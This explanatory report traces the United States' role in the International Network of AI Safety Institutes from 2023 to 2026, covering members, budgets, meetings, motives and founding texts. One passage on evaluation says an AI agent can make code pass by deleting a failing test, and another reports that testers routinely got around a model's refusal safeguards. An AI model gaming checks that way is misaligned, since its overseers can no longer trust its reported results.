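# The United States and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2023 to 2026

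## What the network is and what its members do

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) is a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union that work together on how to test advanced artificial intelligence. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United States proposed the Network in 2024, became its first chair and hosted its first meeting, in San Francisco, that November. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. In 2025 a new US administration renamed the institute and gave it different aims, and at the end of the year the United Kingdom took over the leading role in the Network. The United States is still a member and, according to NIST's *International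 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI models, the trained software behind products such as chatbots. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes. It found that all three were technical bodies inside government, with a mandate for the safety of the most advanced systems rather than AI in general, and that none had regulatory powers. Such an institute can test a model and report its findings, but it cannot order a company to change or withdraw the model. Testing is the core of the work, and the paper also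 describes research into better tests, guidelines for industry and government to adopt, and cooperation with companies and other states.

The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had announced in April 2023 with £100 million, and by autumn 2024 it employed dozens of researchers. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) had about a dozen staff and $10 million at that time.

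The Commerce Department put US AISI inside NIST, which develops methods of measurement and helps industry write voluntary standards. A measurement agency suited the institute, whose main problem was that nobody yet knew how to measure the risks of an AI model. But because NIST does not license AI products or fine the companies that make them, the institute depended, and still depends, on the goodwill of the companies whose models it wants to test. Its current tasks, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Araujo and colleagues reported that critics of the early institutes worried that the institutes might duplicate the work of standards bodies and that closeness to industry might cost them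 their impartiality. Placing the institute in NIST partly addresses the worry about duplication but not the one about impartiality.

The US institute was called US AISI until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since October 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. The institute's place in a technical agency has also become less secure. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information that relied on unnamed officials, said the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. A month later, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally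 to a White House office. ABC News ran that story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

### Ten members of different kinds

The membership has not changed since November 2024. The organizations representing the members have little in common beyond an interest in testing, and Australia belonged for a year before its government announced an institute. The sums in the table come from government announcements and press reports made at different times, so they show only rough scale.

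| Member | Body | Scale and setting |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute, announced November 2025 | A$29.9 million over four years |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, founded November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| European Union | AI Office of the European Commission, founded 2024 | Regulator as well as tester; €46.5 million to set up |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), created January 2025 | Brings together existing state bodies, among them the national measurement laboratory |
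| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute, founded February 2024 | About 23 staff, with a council and a steering committee |
| Kenya | No details of an institute announced by late 2024 | The only African member |
| Republic of Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute, founded November 2024 | Part of a research institute for electronics and telecommunications; plans for at least 30 staff |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute, the former Digital Trust Centre, since May 2024 | Part of a university; S$10 million a year |
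| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute | About eight times the US institute's budget |
| United States | CAISSI, founded November 2023 as US AISI | $10 million a year |

The gap between the last two rows is striking because most of the companies that build the leading models are American. The United States founded the Network, but it gives its own institute about one-eighth of what the British institute receives, according to the Associated Press.

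Unlike the Network's other members, the European AI Office is also a regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from companies that sell general-purpose AI models in Europe, test those models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Inside the Network, it works as a technical institute like the others. When members jointly tested AI agents in 2025, the Office was one of three that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). This dual role is awkward for Washington because NIST now lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among the US institute's duties, while one of the institute's nine partners in the Network enforces Europe's rules on American AI companies.

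Members also differ in how much they do. Australia and Canada led the writing of a research agenda on AI-generated content, and Singapore and the United Kingdom published the findings of the 2025 agent tests. In 2026, Singapore, Canada and France each contributed a paper on an unresolved problem of method. Kenya's role is harder to see. The Australian government named every member except Kenya in its list of those present at the July 2025 directors' meeting.

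### A forum without powers

The Network is a forum that no treaty established. It makes no binding decisions and has no authority over any company. Any member that can compel a developer to act, as the AI Office can, does so under its own law. In their public announcements of 2025 and 2026, the members mention no secretariat or common budget. They describe a coordinating role for one member, which has been the United Kingdom since December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes that role as "helping shape" a rigorous approach to measurement. The public record therefore suggests that the institutes taking part in a joint project supply its staff, computers and money.

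Decisions seem to need close to general agreement. In July 2025 the head of the South Korean institute said that a proposal to rename the Network had failed because some members opposed it (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). This suggests that neither the chair nor the largest members could simply impose a change, though one case does not establish a rule of unanimity, and the Network did adopt the new name five months later.

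The Network therefore produces papers and advice. Its first guidance document, from July 2026, is for "third-party evaluators", testers independent of the company that built the model, who are not required to follow it. Almost everything known about the Network comes from its own members, and their accounts differ in emphasis. NIST credits CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, although the institute only took that name seven months later. The British announcements give the date but do not name a founder.

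Members meet in a different city each time, usually beside a large AI conference or summit:

- November 2024: San Francisco
- July 2025: Vancouver
- December 2025: San Diego
- February 2026: New Delhi (announced in advance)
- July 2026: Seoul

The entry for New Delhi is less certain than the others. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* announced that members would meet at the India AI Impact Summit, which was held there from 16 to 21 February, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). But when UK AISI reviewed the year's work that summer in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it described only the Seoul meeting.

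### What testing involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations are elaborate. In a "human uplift" study, researchers give one group of people an AI model and another group only internet search, set both the same task, and compare how well they do. In "red-teaming", testers attack a model's safeguards to see whether they can get forbidden help out of it. In many simpler evaluations, testers ask the model a list of questions and mark the answers.

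Such a list, with a fixed scoring rule, is called a benchmark. Suppose an institute tests how well a model answers graduate-level science questions, using 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each and giving one point per right answer. Blind guessing would earn about 25%. A model that gets 140 right scores 70%, but a different set of 200 equally difficult questions would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200, or about 3.2 percentage points, which makes the 95% confidence interval roughly 64% to 76%. A rival model's score of 73% would therefore not show that it is better. Once the best models all score near the top, evaluators call the benchmark "saturated" because it no longer distinguishes between them. A model may also score well from memory if its training data included the questions.

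Machines can easily mark multiple-choice answers. For essays or advice, evaluators often have a second model mark the answers against a written scale, and they need to check a sample of its marks against human judgment. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) uses "automated evaluation" for any test in which no person directly judges the individual answers. The field uses the word "evaluation" loosely. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the Network under the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses it for a single set of tasks, but notes that others call this a "benchmark" and keep "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing.

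The score depends on the tester as well as on the model. Elicitation is the work of finding the prompts, tools and settings that draw out a model's performance. Suppose that the model in the example scored 55% when it had to reply at once with a single letter, and 70% only when the tester let it reason at length first. Both scores would be correct. The lower one describes hurried use, but an institute worried about dangerous abilities will usually want the higher one, which shows what the model is capable of. If a tester keeps adjusting the prompt on the same questions that produce the final score, however, the prompt will end up suited to those questions and the score will overstate the model's ability. Two members of the network can therefore test the same model on the same benchmark, both competently, and report different results.

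To compare methods, the members need a model that all of them can run. An open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, are public, so anyone with enough computing power can download and test it without asking the developer. NIST lists two Chinese examples that the US institute assessed in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. With a closed model, testers work through the developer's service and on the developer's terms. Test conditions can still differ with open weights, because companies that host these models sometimes compress them to save money or limit how much text they can take in. The Network's guidance warns that the same model can then differ materially in ability between hosts.

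An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and decides for itself what to do next. A chatbot asked about a software fault will suggest a correction, while an agent can open the files, change the code, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. Testers usually confine agents to a "sandbox", a closed-off computing environment, so that the agents' mistakes do no damage outside it. Agents are also harder to mark, because they can reach a correct result by a bad method. An agent told to make a program pass its tests can repair the program or delete the test that fails. Both get the same score, and only someone who reads the record of the agent's steps can tell which it did.

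## November 2023 to October 2024: why the United States proposed the network

### Agreements with one partner at a time

The Network grew out of bilateral arrangements. The first and most comprehensive was a memorandum of understanding that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries' AI safety institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods and computing infrastructure, and to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also intended to explore staff exchanges and share information, as far as national laws and contracts allowed. An institute's contracts with AI developers, for example, can restrict what it may pass on.

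The two governments also committed to similar arrangements with other countries. Donelan, a British minister, publicly raised the idea of a network on the day of the signing, seven weeks before the American announcement. She told TIME that Britain and America would be "the real driving force in what will become a network of institutes eventually".

Two more arrangements followed within ten days. On 5 April, the US institute and the European AI Office committed to a dialogue on benchmarks, potential risks and technological trends in the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024). On 10 April, during a state visit by the Japanese prime minister, the United States and Japan agreed to support each other in setting up national institutes. They also planned to work on "interoperable standards, methods, and evaluations", according to the White House's *Japan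 Official Visit with State Dinner to the United States* (2024). Interoperable methods are similar enough for one country to use another's results.

The arrangements with Singapore and Canada were less developed. In June, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S.-Singapore Shared Principles and Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the two governments were still "planning" joint work between their institutes, though they already called it "a crucial linkage in a global network". The department had counted the Canadian institute among its partners in May, before it existed. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) dates the launch to 12 November, eight days before the San Francisco meeting.

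The dialogue with the AI Office opened in Washington on 11 July. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024), the participants discussed watermarking (marking AI-generated content so that others can recognize it), government computing infrastructure and the use of AI in weather modelling. The memorandum with Britain focused mainly on testing models for dangerous abilities instead.

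Ten members would also need 45 separate agreements of this sort to link each of them with every other. Britain had made its own with Canada and France, and the European Union and Japan were discussing another, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. The paper described the Network as the logical next step.

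### The two announcements of 21 May 2024

Raimondo announced the plan at the start of the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the summit at Bletchley Park. She also released a strategic vision for the US institute, outlined in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The vision is based on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. It lists three obstacles: a lack of standard metrics for the most advanced models, immature testing methods, and little coordination within or between countries. The institute's goals were to advance the science, spread good practice, and support the institutions and coordination around AI safety. The Network was part of the third goal. Raimondo said that the department would "help launch" it and bring the institutes together later that year in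 the San Francisco area, where the US institute had just established a presence and hoped to recruit.

On the same day the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted a joint text, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They affirmed that international coordination was important to the science of AI safety and expressed an intent to make their technical methods complementary and interoperable. The steps that they "may" take included:

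- sharing information about models, including their capabilities, limitations and risks
- monitoring harms and safety incidents
- exchanging evaluations and data sets, or creating them together
- setting up shared technical resources
- promoting security in research

The statement's promises are weak. The signatories "intend" or "endeavour" to act, and they qualified the most sensitive items with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". They set no budget, deadline or voting rule and named no chair. The Network appears only in the last paragraph, as a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners", and the signatories did not define "key partners". Courtney Lang, writing for the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, said that the statement "establishes" a network. That overstates the text, although CSIS also treats the statement as the Network's founding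 document.

The statement was an annex to the broader Seoul Declaration, in which the participants promised to share best practices by "nurturing networks" among AI safety institutes, research programmes and other relevant institutions, "including supervisory bodies". That wording was wide enough to cover a regulator such as the European AI Office.

British and American officials described the Network's origins differently that day. The UK government's press release said that all the signatories had agreed to launch the Network, which would be made up of bodies similar to the UK's own institute, the world's first. Raimondo's department presented it as an American initiative that built on the Seoul Statement. The two accounts are compatible, because all the signatories shared the ambition, which a British minister had already discussed, and the United States set the date and place for a meeting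 and issued the invitations.

### Kenya joins, Germany and Italy do not

The invitation came on 18 September 2024, the date on NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). Raimondo and Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, said that their departments would jointly host the first meeting on 20 and 21 November, to agree on priorities and start technical work before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The full release, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), names the ten initial members. All of them except Kenya had signed the Seoul Statement. Two other signatories, Germany and Italy, were not initial members.

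Neither secretary gave a reason in the announcement. CSIS noted the change, writing that Kenya would "instead" be the final member for the time being, but did not explain it either. Germany and Italy may not have needed seats of their own because the AI Office represents the whole European Union, but that does not explain why France, also an EU state, got one. France may have had a better claim because it was to host the Paris summit, and because in May its national measurement laboratory and a public research institute for digital science had announced a joint programme for evaluating AI.

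Having an institute does not explain the choice of members either. The invitation was for technical experts from each member's "AI safety institute, or equivalent government-backed scientific office", yet CSIS found that neither Kenya nor Australia had clearly stated whether it would create one. The most likely reasons for including Kenya are geographic and economic. Every other member was a high-income economy, or in the EU's case a bloc of mostly rich states, and none was African. In the same announcement the department stressed that the benefits of AI should be "shared equitably around the globe", which would have been a harder claim to make for a network of ten rich members. This is an inference, and it explains Kenya's inclusion better than the absence of Germany and Italy.

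### The motives and the evidence for them

The shortage of technical capacity is the best-documented motive. When Raimondo signed the memorandum with Britain, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* described tapping "a collective pool of expertise" through staff exchanges. Donelan told TIME that the Americans could "lean on us a little bit" while they set up their institute, because the British one was already running. In November the two host departments gave the same reason for the whole Network. According to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* (NIST, 2024), the fact sheet they issued, members would draw on each other's technical capacity and "minimize duplication of resources".

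CSIS put the typical institute's budget at around $10 million a year and the staff of the more established ones at 20 to 30. Britain was the exception, with about £50 million ($65 million) a year. In return, the United States could offer a proximity to the companies that no other member could easily match. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the US institute, told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on testing.

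Raimondo also said openly that friendly states should write the rules. In May, the secretary said the "rules of the road" for AI should be "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". By September, Raimondo wanted the rules "underpinned by safety, security, and trust" and spoke of working with "allies and like-minded partners". The later wording describes what the rules should contain rather than who should write them, but the group of countries is the same.

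A network without legal powers can affect rules only indirectly. Its members may agree on how to measure a risk, a standards body or regulator may adopt the method, and companies may then have to use it. Officials had this route in mind. Britain and the United States intended to work with other governments on international standards for safety testing, and the Seoul signatories wanted to promote the "development and adoption" of such standards. Lang urged the institutes to take their work on testing to the International Organization for Standardization, a private body in which national delegations negotiate technical standards.

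The wish to avoid conflicting national rules first appears in the official record in November 2024, when the two departments wrote in a fact sheet that they hoped to "avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". The phrase is in neither the May nor the September announcement. By November Donald Trump had won the presidential election, and the outgoing administration had good reason to describe the Network in terms that its successor might accept. The phrase is therefore better evidence of how officials defended the Network than of why they first proposed it.

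The departments did not say whose innovation they had in mind, but CSIS made the connection to American firms. If ten jurisdictions each demand proof of safety by a different measure, companies must pay for ten sets of tests, and CSIS expected the Network's practices to affect mainly US companies. It was most specific about Europe, where the AI Act had created duties for developers of models above 10^25 computing operations but had left the details to codes of practice that the AI Office was to develop by May 2025. CSIS thought the Office might draw on the Network's work, so taking part gave the United States a chance to influence rules for American companies. Microsoft, one of those companies, funded the paper. The reasoning holds up regardless of the funding, but it is an analyst's interpretation of American interests, and no official described them that way in the announcements.

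Only circumstantial evidence supports the idea that the Network would make the US institute harder to abolish. The Biden administration had set up the institute under an executive order of October 2023, and Congress had passed no law to establish it, so a new president could close it without a vote. In July 2024 and again on 21 October, technology companies asked Congress to authorize the institute, which would have given it a basis in law. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that signed the October letter, which CSIS quotes. They argued that continuing NIST's work was essential to American leadership because other nations were "establishing their own AI Safety Institutes".

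A network with an American chair strengthens that argument, because a government that closes its institute also gives up its place in the network. But the companies were asking for a law and did not present the Network as a form of protection, and none of the three American announcements of 2024 mentions such a purpose. Raimondo had promised in May to hold the meeting "later this year", and the hosts wanted results before Paris, so its date two weeks after the election does not suggest that purpose either.

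### The National Security Memorandum of October 2024

Four weeks before the meeting, President Joe Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI, which set out how federal agencies should develop, use and guard against the technology. The memorandum made the US institute the government's main contact with private developers for voluntary testing and gave it 180 days to pursue tests of at least two advanced models before their release. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and malicious behavior by a model acting on its own. The institute also had to write guidance for developers and report to the president every year. The section that assigns these tasks contains nothing on foreign partners.

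A separate section covers international work and puts the State Department in the lead. The department had 120 days to write a strategy, with Commerce and other agencies, for promoting international norms on AI. The strategy was to cover allies and partners, the United Nations, the Group of Seven and "technical organizations", and to include guidance on engaging with competitors. Raimondo and Blinken had invited the Network's members only five weeks earlier, but the section does not name the Network, which would fit among the technical organizations. The deadline for the strategy was 21 February 2025, a month after the next president took office.

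Cooperation with allies was nonetheless one of the memorandum's three objectives. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024) is a commentary on the memorandum by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a defense and foreign policy think tank. In it, Geoffrey Gertz welcomed this objective but questioned how much weight the government would give to multilateral work. American controls on exports of advanced chips had led several countries to worry that Washington might decide alone who gets powerful AI. Gertz's doubt also applies to the Network, because some of the governments that Washington hoped to recruit for common standards were potential buyers of American chips.

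### The argument over China's absence

None of the three American announcements about the Network mentions China. Raimondo's "societies that uphold human rights" implicitly excludes its government, and the White House warned in the memorandum of "losing ground to strategic competitors". Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was explicit. In remarks recorded for the San Francisco meeting, he stressed that the Chinese Communist Party should not get to "write the rules of the road", TIME reported. Raimondo had used the same phrase without naming China. It is therefore a well-supported inference that competition with China was part of the administration's thinking, but only Schumer stated it as a motive.

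It is less obvious how a testing network would help the United States keep pace with China, since joint tests do not make American models any better. Kelly told CSIS that "safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation". CSIS compared safety work to the brakes on a car, without which people would drive far more slowly. Neither Kelly nor CSIS offered measurements of the effect. On the eve of the meeting, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a more direct approach, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI at or above human level in every field.

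The case for leaving China out rests on trust and speed. Members hoped to share evaluations and information about the risks of particular models, some of it sensitive. Questions that test whether a model can help with a biological weapon also show what such help looks like, and a developer that obtains them can train a model to pass the test. The Seoul signatories therefore listed research security among their aims. CSIS warned that even institutes in closely allied countries might face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models. It also expected a larger group to lose some of its "nimbleness and consensus".

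Without China, the group lacks a country with leading developers. On the first day of the meeting, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that, according to TIME, was thought to be the first to rival o1, OpenAI's model for step-by-step reasoning. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) set out what a wider group would gain and lose, rating three possible groupings on how quickly they could respond to changes in AI, how widely others would accept their standards, and how much expertise they had.

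| Grouping | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul texts | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for the most advanced models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents and recovering from them |
| Globally inclusive | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

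The ratings are one researcher's judgments, and they concern standards rather than joint tests. In Fort's view, including China would slow standard-setting somewhat and add some legitimacy, with no loss of expertise. Fort recommended using all three groupings side by side, with the institutes providing consistency between them.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, went further in its response to the October memorandum, *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum*. It warned against "a purely competitive approach" and called active work with strategic competitors "critical" to American security. Such work had a recent precedent. The White House noted in its fact sheet on the memorandum, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI*, that China had co-sponsored a United Nations resolution.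 Washington was evidently willing to agree on general principles with Beijing, but not to share tests.

Leaving China out does little harm if the Network's members mainly want to exchange sensitive methods and agree quickly on how to use them. But if they want every leading developer to meet a minimum standard of safety, they need China, however good their methods are. Members can test Chinese models whose weights are published, as the US institute did in 2026, which reduces the problem. They cannot test those models before release, though, and the Network gives them no channel for persuading the developers to fix what they find. The hosts did invite scientists from governments outside the Network to San Francisco, but their fact sheet does not name those governments.

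### What CSIS recommended before the first meeting

The Seoul Statement had left nearly all practical questions undecided, and the nine recommendations in the CSIS paper were meant to settle these questions before November. Allen and Adamson advised members to start with a few projects they could finish and to publish a research agenda. Members would then develop a common approach to testing, beginning by agreeing on the meaning of terms such as red-teaming. Allen and Adamson also advised members to state the Network's mission and scope, possibly with a full list of the risks they would test for. The San Francisco meeting and the Paris summit were to be the deadlines.

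CSIS suggested that the institutes meet perhaps every six months and begin early with exchanges of researchers, which cost relatively little. It thought it was too early to assign fixed specialisms, but wanted the more mature institutes (the American, British and Singaporean) to do more of the work while newcomers such as Kenya and Australia made narrower contributions. It also recommended that members keep meeting around the international AI summits, even though the summits were shifting from safety toward adoption and safety would be only one of five topics in Paris. CSIS saw an advantage in this shift because it gave the institutes an audience for the argument that safety helps adoption.

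The Network had no leader at that point and worked by consensus, or by letting members opt in. CSIS wanted each member's influence to depend on the money, staff and expertise it contributed. It said that the United States should aspire to lead but should commit enough resources to "deserve" it. Britain was spending far more on its institute, so the principle favored Britain at least as much as the United States. The administration had asked Congress for another $47.7 million for the American institute and related work on AI research, standards and testing, which would have narrowed the gap considerably.

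The last two recommendations concerned outsiders. CSIS wanted the Network to supply technical knowledge to bodies staffed mostly by diplomats. The Group of Seven's code of conduct, for example, contains instructions for developers to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks but little guidance on how to do so. CSIS also wanted the Network to welcome new members that could show a minimum of expertise and capacity, and to let other interested countries take part through partnerships with organizations such as the OECD. The existing membership did not follow that rule, since Kenya and Australia had joined without an institute, while China, which would have had little trouble passing a test of technical ability alone, was not a member.

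## November 2024: the San Francisco meeting and the mission statement

The Commerce and State Departments hosted the Network's first meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024 at the Golden Gate Club in San Francisco's Presidio. All ten members sent representatives, and hundreds of people from government, industry and universities took part, according to GovTech's *Nations Discuss AI, Ahead of New Presidential Administration*, a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle story. Axios' *AI's global safety dance* (2024) reported officials from more than a dozen countries, which suggests that a few governments outside the Network also sent people. The most prominent company executive to speak was Dario Amodei of the AI developer Anthropic. IBM, Apple and Salesforce were also represented.

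The agenda had three topics, and the hosts wanted progress on each before the Paris summit in February. The first was synthetic content. The European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024) describes planned discussions of techniques for showing where content came from, and of safeguards against illegal output such as child sexual abuse material. Governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. The second topic was testing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Members wanted a shared understanding of how to run evaluations, so that one institute's tests could eventually complement another's, and they had a small pilot test to discuss. The third topic was risk assessment, on which they had a joint statement ready to endorse.

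### Raimondo on trust, Amodei on mandatory tests

Raimondo gave the keynote address. SecurityWeek's *US Gathers Allies to Talk AI Safety* quotes its core argument: "Safety breeds trust. Trust speeds adoption. Adoption leads to more innovation." Kelly had already made the same case to CSIS. In the prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, Raimondo added that the institute's work would spare the industry "overly burdensome regulation". Raimondo also compared AI with supply chains, which had become brittle because companies optimized them only for efficiency and profit. That comparison is an argument against leaving companies to themselves, and it fits poorly with a system of voluntary testing.

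Raimondo also made a stricter demand in the speech: "If we can't certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn't be released." A few paragraphs later, she described the US institute as "not a regulator". No American agency certified AI systems as safe, and the institute could not stop a release.

Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said during a panel that "we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024). The large developers had written their own safety policies describing how they would test models and respond to dangerous results. Amodei objected that nobody could verify whether a company followed its policy. Public attention and employees' concern had created some pressure, but he did not expect it to be enough.

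A test published that week illustrates the problem. Before Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American and British institutes tested its abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, along with the safeguards meant to make it refuse harmful requests. Both found that testers could "routinely" get around the safeguards, TIME reported, and noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models. Anthropic had agreed to the test voluntarily, and the institutes had no power to make it act on the result.

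Miller (2024), in *Mandatory testing of AI systems needed soon, Anthropic CEO says*, reported that Amodei thought a mandate would be necessary within the next year or so because he believed AI could outperform the smartest people as soon as 2026. He also warned that the rules had to be flexible, since the technology was changing fast and the worst dangers were still hypothetical. A law that prescribed today's tests might soon require companies to run useless ones. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in a mandate, because it already submitted models for testing and a mandate would have imposed the same burden on competitors that did not. The politics were difficult even in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill earlier that year that would have required some testing of the largest models.

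### The mission statement, clause by clause

The short founding text is dated 21 November (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). NIST announced on 20 November that all ten members had already agreed to it, so the delegates did not negotiate it in San Francisco.

The mission statement opens by describing the members as AI safety institutes and "government mandated offices" that work on safety and evaluation. The second phrase covered the European AI Office and members that had not yet founded an institute. The members then affirm the Seoul Statement of May 2024 and call themselves "technical organisations". Their stated aims are to make AI safer, to explain the dangers of advanced systems to governments and the public, and to "suggest solutions". They also claim a role in "guiding" responsible development and deployment, but the statement does not tell companies what to do.

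The third paragraph of the mission statement describes the Network as a "forum" for technical experts from many countries, in which members are to build a common understanding of risks and of measures to reduce them. This understanding is meant to support the adoption of "interoperable principles and best practices". The members would thus supply the technical basis for standards, and standards bodies, regulators or companies would decide whether to use it.

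Two phrases in the same paragraph concern countries outside the small group of leading AI developers. The members recognize "the importance of cultural and linguistic diversity". This matters to a testing network partly for technical reasons, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Korean or Swahili, and an institute that tests only in English would miss the failure. The members also want the benefits of AI to reach "countries at all stages of development". Hong Yuen Poon, a senior official in Singapore's digital ministry, explained the concern behind such language during a panel, where, according to Axios, he said that Singapore took the misuse of AI seriously but was also mindful of its "missed use", meaning lost opportunities. In the statement, the members do not promise poorer countries money, computing power or access to models.

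The members then set out four priority areas, each with a qualification.

| Area | What the members plan | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and share the most relevant results | Sharing "as appropriate" |
| Testing | Work towards common best practices for testing advanced systems | Joint tests and the exchange of national results "may" follow, "as appropriate" |
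| Guidance | Facilitate shared approaches, for example to interpreting test results | "where appropriate" |
| Inclusion | Engage countries and other partners in all regions by sharing information and technical tools | "where appropriate" |

The entry on guidance is the vaguest, but it addresses a real problem. Common tests are of limited use to governments until the institutes also agree on what the scores mean. For example, two institutes can agree that a model answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly and still disagree about whether that is alarming.

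The statement imposes no obligations. Its verbs are "aim", "intend", "plan" and "hope", and it contains no deadlines, budget or powers over companies. It also sets no threshold for action, such as a test result at which the members would alert one another, warn the public or ask a developer to delay a release. The members left out the list of risks that CSIS had suggested. At a session with the US institute in September, academics and civil society leaders had asked for "greater transparency" about the Network's aims and for a scope that covered a spectrum of risks and harms, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024). The mission statement partly meets the first request but leaves the second open, because it names no particular risk.

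The mission statement also leaves out catastrophic risks. Its strongest phrase is "potential global risks", and it does not mention extinction, weapons or loss of control over AI systems. In their speeches, by contrast, Raimondo spoke of "the possibility of human extinction", and Amodei spoke of catastrophic outcomes, bioterrorism and losing control of AI. The members did not explain the milder wording. The most likely reason is that ten governments could all sign it, whether they cared most about biological weapons, fraud or being left behind. The wording allows the Network to test for the gravest dangers, but a member that wanted such tests could not cite the statement to insist on them.

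### Six qualities of a risk assessment

A second document, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), contains more of the technical substance. According to the European Commission, the European AI Office and the United Kingdom coordinated it. An evaluation measures what a model can do, while a risk assessment also covers how likely harm is, how bad it would be and what might prevent it.

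The members named six qualities that an assessment should have. The table's hypothetical examples involve an institute that wants to know whether a new model could help criminals break into hospital computer systems.

| Quality | What the members ask for | What the evaluator might do |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable | Results that can directly inform proportionate countermeasures | Decide before the test which score would call for stronger safeguards |
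| Transparent | Openness about methods and results, as far as possible | Publish the method and the overall score, but withhold working attack code |
| Comprehensive | Several methods, and a link to real-world harm | Combine automated tasks with expert red-teaming, and estimate the effect on patients if the model had millions of users |
| Multistakeholder | Views from different disciplines and from people whom the risk affects | Ask hospital technicians and doctors to help interpret the results |
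| Iterative | Assessment at regular intervals, before and after release | Repeat the test after each major update and follow reports of misuse |
| Reproducible | Documentation that lets independent testers repeat the work | Record the model version, tools, prompts and settings |

The first quality comes closest to a rule. If an institute decides in advance that a model needs stronger safeguards when it completes more than 20% of a set of intrusion tasks, a result of 26% indicates that the model needs them. Without an agreed figure, the developer can argue afterwards that 26% is acceptable, and the institute can respond only with its own opinion. The members recommend estimating risk against criteria "such as tolerance levels or thresholds" and note that an assessor "can" define a tolerance in advance, but they do not propose any figures.

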